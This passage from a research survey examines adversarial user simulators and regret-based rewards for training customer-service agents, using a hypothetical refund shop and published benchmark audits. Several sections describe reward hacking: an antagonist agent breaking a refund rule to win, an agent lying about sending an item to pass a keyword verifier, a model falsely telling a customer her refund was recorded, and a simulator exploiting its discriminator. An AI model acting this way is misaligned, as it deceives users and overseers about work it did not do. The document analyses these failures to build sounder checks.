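The table shows how often systems built on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model persuaded the trained, more resistant user to donate. The last column counts a success only if the user's replies up to that point were consistently rational.

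| System | Success | Success with a rational user |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human conversations only | 57.6% | 45.5% |
| Hand-built planning aids, no self-play | 61.6% | 38.4% |
| Full MASP | 78.8% | 56.6% |
| MASP without the planning aids | 62.6% | 39.4% |

With only 99 test conversations, the 95% confidence interval for MASP's 11-point advantage over imitation in the last column runs from about −2 to 24 points. Self-play seems to have helped mainly in combination with the planning aids, which open the conversation and prompt the system to ask for a commitment. Without them, the system trained by self-play did only slightly better than imitation on plain success and worse when the user had to be rational. No people took part as users, but MASP kept its lead across three different simulated users, with a success rate of 73.7% against the hardest, compared with 61.6% for the planning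 aids alone.

### Simulators that earn rewards for realism

*MIMESIS*, also from October 2026, doesn't reward the simulator for the agent's failure at all. It first trains a model to predict what people wrote next in their conversations with assistants, using 21.2 million examples. It then uses 2,155 conversations in which people had explained why they sent each message. Finally, it applies reinforcement learning on 24 tasks. In one of these, the simulator plays a customer with an assigned habit, such as adding requirements late in the conversation, and earns

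(2.0e + 1.5p + 1.0n + 0.5c) / 5.0.

Here, e measures whether the habit appears, p whether it appears at a suitable point, n whether the customer sounds natural, and c whether she stays consistent with the scenario. The reward is halved if she describes the habit instead of acting it out.

Consistency makes up only a tenth of this reward, so a customer who ignored the facts of the scenario but did everything else perfectly would still earn 0.9. That could be a serious weakness in a model meant to act out an adversary's scripts, because the comparison between two learners relies on the customer following the same specification in every conversation.

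The frozen model should also be about as hard to serve as a real customer. *MIMESIS* reports that a fixed GPT-5.5 agent succeeded in 63.6% of its τ-bench conversations with real people, but in 82.4% to 84.4% when one of three leading commercial models played the customer. With simulators trained to play the customer, the agent's success rate came within 10.3 points of its rate with real people. An overly helpful simulated customer would tend to shrink the gap in PAIRED, because it might never expose weaknesses that a real customer would.

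After training, *MIMESIS* freezes its simulator and uses it to train agents. Across eight environments, these agents averaged 29.5 with nine simulated users they had not encountered in training, while agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user averaged 26.1. Adding private notes on how the simulated user had reacted to each reply raised the average to 31.1. All nine test users were language models.

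In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested whether such training helps with real people. They trained copies of a small assistant with different simulated users, keeping everything else the same. One simulator was a language model told to play a user. Another was the same model fine-tuned on what people wrote in real chatbot conversations. Neither simulator earned a reward or changed while the assistants learned.

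In the study, published in May 2026, 283 people then worked on a piece of writing over at least five turns. At each turn they saw replies from two assistants and chose the one they preferred.

| Comparison | Share of choices won by the first assistant |
|---|---|
| Trained with the role-playing model vs. untrained | 50.6% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned model vs. untrained | 58.1% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned model vs. trained with the role-playing model | 57.3% |

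Training with the role-playing model raised the assistant's score in conversations with that model from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but people liked it no better than the untrained version. Giving the role-playing model personas and real opening messages helped on a separate benchmark, but less than fine-tuning did. Using a larger role-playing model did not significantly improve results further.

An adversary's reward could be misleading for the same reason. If the antagonist has learned to do well with one particular simulator, it will beat the protagonist without being better at serving people. Suh and colleagues suggest testing assistants with simulators they did not train with, as a cheaper substitute for a study with people. This would be easy with scripted customers, because a developer could give the same specification to a different frozen model and check whether the gap remains. Their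 study covers only writing tasks, however, and they leave goal-directed work such as τ-bench to future research.

A developer might reward the adversary for realism as well as for the gap, but a realism reward can make it less realistic. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, use a language-model judge to score how hard it is to tell a simulated reply from a real user's. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) instead uses a discriminator, a model trained to tell real conversations from simulated ones. When the discriminator was trained only once, the simulator learned to exploit its mistakes and became less natural than with no such reward. Retraining the discriminator repeatedly prevented this.

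### The search for a simulator rewarded for a gap

None of these simulators compares two learners. *EAU* (2026) instead uses a separate model to revise the simulated user and the environment based on the agent's conversations and training statistics, so the user can adapt without being trained.

Three further searches of arXiv for papers from 2025 and 2026 found no user simulator rewarded for the gap between two learners. The closest match was *ROTATE*, whose regret-maximising partners are teammates rather than users. The searches did not cover the wider web, news, discussion forums or unpublished work inside companies, so such a simulator may well exist.

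## Which impossible user demands regret excludes

Nobody appears to have published a user simulator rewarded for the gap between two agents, so this section uses the refund shop as a hypothetical example in place of an experiment. Suppose the adversary writes a customer's specification, including the outcome the verifier accepts, and a frozen model plays the customer. Each learner has four conversations with the customer. The verifier scores each conversation 1 or 0, and the adversary's reward is the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average. The shop's agent has one tool for refunds and another for exchanges.

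### One demand at a time

The table gives the expected returns for each demand. The last row is an ordinary, useful customer, included for comparison.

| Demand | Can an agent succeed honestly? | Antagonist | Protagonist | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund the kettle but leave the order unchanged | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Change the delivery address (no tool for it) | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Names the toaster, then corrects herself to the kettle; neither learner copes yet | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
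| Refund or exchange, never says which; both learners guess | Only by luck | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Refund or exchange, never says which; antagonist has a hint | Only by luck | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Refund or exchange, answers when asked; only the antagonist asks | Yes | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Refund or exchange, answers when asked; both learners ask | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Refund after 45 days, verifier accepts only a refund; antagonist breaks the rule | No | 1 | 0 | 1 |
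| Send a spare lid (no tool for it), verifier looks only for the word "sent"; antagonist lies | No | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Refund on an order that doesn't exist; a judge wrongly passes one failure in ten | No | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Ordinary refund; protagonist succeeds four times in five | Yes | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Regret steers the adversary away from the contradictory demand and the missing tool. But the customer who never states her choice, the two illegitimate wins and the unreliable judge each give the adversary a higher reward than the useful customer does.

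### Demands that earn nothing

The contradictory customer wants her money back and insists that nothing on her order change. No final database meets both conditions, so both learners fail however skilled they are. They also both fail when a request needs the missing address tool. Once the adversary has found any customer with a positive gap, it gets less reward for these impossible demands than for that customer, so training discourages it from writing them. The developer doesn't have to list contradictions or missing tools in advance.

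*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) removes tools to test whether agents recognise that a task has become infeasible. It runs several agents on a task, keeps the successful runs, and removes every tool that all of those runs used. This is strong evidence, but not proof, that the task can no longer be done, because an untried route might avoid the missing tools. In a shop this small, the developer can find out for certain by reading the code, since only one tool can write a refund.

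The gap on an impossible demand is reliably zero only if every failure earns the same reward. In *τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026), a simulated customer leaves if the agent asks too many unnecessary questions, and the agent earns −1. Suppose the refund shop used this rule and other failures still earned 0. With a customer whose order doesn't exist, an antagonist that gave up quickly would earn 0, and a protagonist that kept asking questions until she left would earn −1. The gap would be 1, although neither learner could have helped her.

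Zero also hides useful customers, such as the one who confuses the toaster and the kettle, until one of the learners can serve her.

### A refund or an exchange

Two customers send a shop the same message, saying that a kettle arrived cracked and asking the shop to resolve the problem. The first customer's verifier accepts only an exchange, while the second's accepts only a refund. Neither customer will say which she wants, even if the agent asks.

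As in the T-shaped mazes, each task is possible, but no agent can serve both customers reliably. Against an adversary, the protagonist's best strategy is to guess evenly, which leaves half a point of irreducible regret.

The antagonist knows no more than the protagonist does, but at least one of its four guesses is nearly always right. Subtracting the protagonist's average score from the antagonist's average would bring the gap to zero if both learners guessed alike, but not if their habits differed. If the antagonist chose an exchange 70% of the time and the protagonist 40%, the adversary would earn 0.3 by writing customers who want exchanges.

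Asking these customers what they want never helps, so an agent that is even slightly penalized for extra messages would also learn the bad habit of not asking.

Now suppose the customer states her choice when the agent asks. A single policy can then serve both customers perfectly, and the protagonist can remove all its regret by learning to ask. Early in training, though, an antagonist that asks may earn 1 while a protagonist that guesses earns 0.5, the same scores as when the antagonist receives a hint about a silent customer. The gap closes only when the protagonist starts asking. Until then, a developer can't distinguish the two cases from the gap alone, but can check the antagonist's winning conversation to see whether the customer stated her choice before the agent acted.

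Coding benchmarks have a similar fault when a test checks something that contradicts the instruction or is missing from it. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) compares two revisions of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. When an instruction and its test disagree, the revision by the company Z.ai adds the test's requirement to the instruction. The other revision, Terminal-Bench 2.1, more often relaxes the test to accept any correct solution, because a fuller instruction gives away part of the answer. In the shop, Z.ai's repair would have the customer say that she wants an exchange, and Terminal-Bench 2.1's would have the verifier accept either outcome. Both would remove the false gap, but they would also remove any reason to ask her what she wants. Having her answer that question when asked would keep asking as part of the task.

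A customer's request can also become ambiguous during a conversation. Sharma and colleagues print a conversation from τ-bench's retail tasks in which the customer first wants to return a broken office chair, then asks to exchange it for the same item. After the agent lists the alternatives, she picks a black leather chair instead. The agent tells her it has made that exchange, but its tool call exchanges the old chair for an identical one. Sharma and colleagues count this as an agent failure, and the agent's final message was false. But the customer had asked for both exchanges at different points, and a verifier that accepts one outcome could match only one of those requests.

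### Wins that should not count

The customer with the 45-day-old kettle produces the largest possible gap when the antagonist breaks the shop's rule and the protagonist obeys it. This fits the definition of regret, because the refund tool doesn't check dates and the best available return is therefore 1. The adversary can keep getting reward from such customers until the protagonist, which trains on the same verifier, learns to break the rule too.

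Regret can fail to exclude an impossible demand when a tool is missing and the verifier is weak. If the verifier only searches the agent's messages for the word "sent", an antagonist that lies will beat an honest protagonist every time. Agents do make false claims like this. In another conversation from Sharma and colleagues, the model Kimi K2.6 told a customer that it had submitted her return and recorded a refund of $384.62, when it had only looked up her account and order. A database check fails this run, but a judge that reads only the messages might pass it.

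Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, found errors of this kind in established tests of tool use. Three experts reviewed 496 runs across four benchmark families, including τ²-bench's retail tasks, and disagreed with the official verdict on 92 (18.5%). Some verifiers rejected correct work because the reference answer was wrong or the comparison too rigid. Some language-model judges gave credit for tasks the agent had not completed. Judges' verdicts also varied between evaluations of the same setup, and over 23 evaluations on LiveMCPBench the score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%.

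An unreliable judge can create a gap for any impossible demand, because noise in its scores raises the best score above the average. This gap is smaller than the one created by a lie that always works. Vaghasiya and colleagues suggest letting programs check the facts first. In their benchmark, Tool-Veritas, a language model judges only what the programs cannot check, such as the quality of a confirmation, and it cannot overrule a failed check. Its verdicts matched the experts' in 95.5% of cases. In the refund shop, checking the database first would stop a fluent message from earning credit for a refund that isn't recorded there.

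### Requests the agent should refuse

Whether a forbidden request is impossible depends on which outcome the verifier accepts. The table shows the reward three agents would receive under three verifiers when the customer wants a refund after 45 days.

| The verifier accepts | Agent refuses and explains | Agent issues the refund | Agent does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unchanged database and a clear refusal | 1 | 0 | 0 |
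| Any unchanged database | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only a refund | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the verifier rewards a correct refusal, the task can be solved by refusing. The adversary then earns 1 when the antagonist refuses and the protagonist gives in, and this gap reflects a real weakness in the protagonist. If the verifier accepts only a refund, the adversary also earns 1 when the antagonist gives in and the protagonist refuses, but the protagonist learns to give in.

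A developer can prevent this by not letting the adversary choose the accepted outcome. The adversary would write the delivery date, and a program would apply the 30-day rule to decide whether the database should contain a refund. The same program could require a refusal when an order doesn't exist or the agent has no suitable tool. Many impossible demands would then give the agent useful practice in saying no and in not claiming to have done something it hasn't done.

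Scoring a refusal depends more on the judge than scoring a refund does, because the database stays the same whether the agent explains the refusal carefully or does nothing. The developer also needs to include customers the agent should help, or the agent may learn to refuse everyone.

### What each check proves

Replaying a reference solution is the most direct test of whether a task is possible. A person or program supplies a sequence of tool calls, and the developer runs it in a fresh copy of the shop and checks whether the verifier accepts the result.

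*SENTINEL* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) builds retail customers around such a solution. A language model first works out a sequence of tool calls, which the program executes in the shop's database. The model then writes a customer whose request should lead to those calls. The customers target the agent's recent mistakes, such as choosing the wrong variant of a product. On τ²-bench's retail tasks, this method raised a 4-billion-parameter model's success rate from 66.4% to 74.9%, while reinforcement learning on a fixed set of general tasks reached 69.0%. *SENTINEL* compares whole training methods, so the result does not show how much the replayed solutions contributed.

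A successful replay proves that the accepted database is reachable, but not that the customer's words lead there. A task whose customer never chooses between a refund and an exchange still passes, because the reference solution calls the exchange tool regardless. SENTINEL's instructions tell the writing model to make each request specific enough to determine the right actions, but the replay doesn't check that it did. A reachable task can also be too easy or too hard. *Automating Benchmark Design* (Dsouza, Vishwakarma and colleagues, 2025) generated τ-bench airline tasks from sampled sequences of actions. With randomly chosen settings, the agent's success rate missed the target by 37 percentage points on average. When Claude Opus 4.1 adjusted the settings after seeing the results, the average miss fell to about 8 points.

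The developer can check separately that the agent can obtain every fact it needs. For each order number, item and choice in the reference solution, a program would look for a source: something the customer will disclose, the result of an earlier tool call, or the text of the shop's policy. τ²-bench makes this easier by listing what each customer knows and doesn't know. The check would reject the silent customer, because nothing reveals that she wants an exchange, and any task that requires an order number the agent could only guess. Passing the check proves that an agent could gather the facts, but not that it would know which questions to ask.

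A rule-compliance check deals with illegitimate wins. The 30-day rule is easy to test in code by comparing the delivery and refund dates. Other rules, such as asking for confirmation before changing an order, require reading the conversation. The size of the penalty also matters. SENTINEL subtracts 0.5 if the agent changes an order without the required authentication. With that penalty in the refund shop, an antagonist that broke a rule would still earn 0.5 and beat a protagonist that followed the rules and earned 0. Setting the return of every rule-breaking run to zero, for both learners, would remove the incentive. The adversary would then earn nothing from the 45-day customer whose verifier accepts only a refund.

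Finally, rules for the customer's conduct help distinguish an agent's own mistakes from failures where the customer never gave it a chance. The five rules that Sharma and colleagues use, such as staying consistent and letting the task progress, reveal little about whether the goal is achievable, because a customer can ask politely, consistently and sincerely for a refund on an order that doesn't exist.

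The table shows which faults each check should catch. It assumes that a program, and not an unreliable judge, scores the replay.

| Demand or customer | Replayed solution | Facts obtainable | Rule compliance | Customer's conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing tool | Rejects | Accepts | No honest win to check | Accepts |
| Refund or exchange, never stated | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts | Probably rejects |
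| Refund after 45 days, verifier accepts only a refund | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| Customer stalls instead of giving a fact she should disclose | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Solvable, but neither learner succeeds yet | Accepts | Accepts | No win to check | Accepts |

No single check accepts every sound customer and rejects every unsound one. SPADE's automatic gates test for some of the same problems, but they rely on a language model to detect missing information.

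A verified reference solution could replace the antagonist. Its return is 1, so the gap would be one minus the protagonist's success rate, and the adversary would be rewarded for the customer who confuses the toaster and the kettle. But the adversary would be rewarded most for customers the protagonist always fails, even those far beyond its abilities. That would make it a minimax adversary again, restricted to demands that passed the checks. The antagonist would still be useful for finding customers whom a learner of similar skill to the protagonist can already serve.

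### Difficult customers who follow the conduct rules

Sharma and colleagues' system, StressSim, shows how far an adversary can get under such rules. For each task, it searches for instructions that maximise

−(share of sub-tasks completed) − β · (1 if the conversation is invalid, otherwise 0).

The main experiments set the penalty β to 5. The search selects instructions for a high average score, so if the penalty is small, instructions that produce some invalid conversations can still win. Suppose new instructions lower the completed share from 0.6 to 0.3 but make one conversation in ten invalid. With β = 2, the adversary gains 0.3 and loses 0.2, so the new instructions raise its score by 0.1. With β = 5, it loses 0.5, and the new instructions lower its score by 0.2.

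On τ-bench's retail tasks, the chance of succeeding four times out of four fell from 0.320 to 0.100 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 0.296 to 0.112 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The judge rated every customer tuned against these two agents valid at the first attempt, compared with 96% of standard customers. In the other experiments, Sharma and colleagues discarded invalid conversations and retried, so the published success rates count only valid ones.

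Most of these customers could be served. Gemini still had a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in four conversations, and when a program checks the database, one success is enough to show that a task is possible. For the remaining tasks, evidence that they are possible has to come from elsewhere, such as a reference solution.

Sharma and colleagues also came close to measuring the gap between two agents by giving GPT-5.6 Sol the customers they had tuned against Gemini.

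| Customers | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gap, with Sol as antagonist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.480 | 0.588 | −0.108 |
| Tuned against Gemini | 0.524 | 0.384 | 0.140 |

These are success rates in single conversations. The tuned customers sharply lowered Gemini's success rate and had no measurable effect on Sol's, so they were difficult because of Gemini's weaknesses, not because their goals were impossible. The customers wrote their messages live, so they could have treated the two agents differently, but nothing had rewarded them for helping Sol.

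The validity judge is weakest at checking whether the customer has supplied every necessary fact, which is the check that matters most for silent customers. Two people labelled 100 conversations using the same rules as the judge. Agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On the conduct rules, the judge's kappa with each person ranged from 0.73 to 1. On whether the customer had supplied every necessary fact, it was only 0.34 with one person and 0.74 with the other, and the two people's kappa with each other was only 0.53. The judge mostly erred by rejecting conversations that the people accepted, which discards good customers but lets fewer bad ones through.

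Some accepted behaviour also looks doubtful. The customer exchanging the office chair opens one message with "chef's knife ready", and the customer Kimi misled sends four messages in a row about a return label after learning it would come by email. Sharma and colleagues present both conversations as representative agent failures. They also warn that if a judge, instead of a database, decided whether the task succeeded, an adversary might learn to exploit the judge.

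### Changing a task without changing its verifier

*EnvHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) starts from existing tasks and never edits their verifiers. Its adversary is a language model that reads an agent's successful and failed attempts, looks for weaknesses, and writes a layer of code around the task. The layer can replay some actions before the agent starts, so that, for example, a mug begins inside a closed drawer. It can also block certain actions or hide part of what the agent would see.

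Keeping the verifier sound rules out some of the faults in the refund shop, such as accepting only a forbidden refund, but the task can still become impossible. Blocking the refund tool would create a missing-tool demand. Replaying a refund of the toaster before the conversation begins would put the agent in a state that the shop can reach, but nobody could succeed from there if the verifier expects only the kettle's refund and no tool reverses a refund.

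Huang and colleagues therefore test each change by having the agent make five fresh attempts. The adversary then accepts, revises or rejects the change, with up to five rounds of revision. They tell the adversary that a success rate of zero is useless if the task is impossible, and that frequent time-outs are a warning sign. But five failures are weak evidence that a task is impossible, because an agent that succeeds 20% of the time would fail all five attempts about a third of the time, and one that succeeds 10% of the time would do so 59% of the time.

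The method adjusted difficulty well. Huang and colleagues used it to alter 100 simulated household tasks so that the agent would succeed on each one 40% to 60% of the time. Only 6% of the original tasks were in that range, because the agent always solved or always failed most of them. After the changes, 80% were. The agent sometimes solved each of these, so at least 80% of the altered tasks were possible.

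Hard but possible changes became scarcer as the agent improved. In the third round of an experiment on software repair, the agent already solved about a third of the training tasks every time. The adversary's attempts to make these tasks harder either had no effect or reduced success to zero, and none was kept after the five revisions. Huang and colleagues do not say how many of the tasks with zero success had become impossible. They tested the method on household, web, software and office tasks, but not on conversations with users. The method also requires an environment that the developer can reset, so it suits a simulated shop better than a live one.

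### How often user tasks are faulty

Audits of existing tasks give a rough idea of how much the checks need to catch. Singh and colleagues generated 580 customer-service and similar tasks, each meant to have a clear objective, enough information, a working reference solution and no conflict with policy. They replayed the solutions automatically, then reviewed every task by hand and found 101 that needed correction. They don't say how many of the 101 were unsolvable. A person also completed selected tasks that every model had failed in every trial, which shows that those tasks were possible.

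*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) found far fewer problems in τ²-bench's 114 telecom tasks, with no major faults and five minor ones, but it examined the tasks without running them. Such an audit can miss faults, as *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found when revising a set of 731 software tasks. An agent that only compared instructions, tests and reference solutions flagged 161 tasks. The researchers then ran four combinations of agents and models on every task and identified another 39 by looking for reasonable solutions that the tests had rejected.

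The table sets these results beside the other audits. The two coding benchmarks involve no simulated users.

| Audit | What it examined | Problems found | What counted as a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | 580 user tasks | 101 (17%) | Needed correction |
| Vaghasiya and colleagues | 496 tool-use runs | 92 (19%) | Experts disagreed with the verdict |
| *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* | 114 telecom user tasks | 5 (4%) | Minor faults only |
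| *SWE-Bench Pro V2* | 731 coding tasks | 480 (66%) | Repaired or removed |
| *Benchmarks as Software* | 89 command-line tasks | 28 (31%) | Revised, 16 of them for mismatched instructions and tests |

These figures don't measure the rate of impossible demands, because many of the faults make a task too easy or cause a verifier to reject one correct solution while accepting another. The figures also come from tasks that nobody had selected for a large gap between two learners, and that selection could greatly increase the share of faulty tasks. Suppose 20 of 1,000 generated customers have a verifier fault that gives a gap of 1, and no sound customer has a gap above 0.9. If the program stored the 40 customers with the largest gaps for further training, half of them would be faulty, compared with 2% of the original set.

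Human review would catch many of these, but it is slow. The experts who worked with Vaghasiya and colleagues needed almost 11 minutes per task. At that pace, one reviewer would need more than four hours for a single round of 24 customers.
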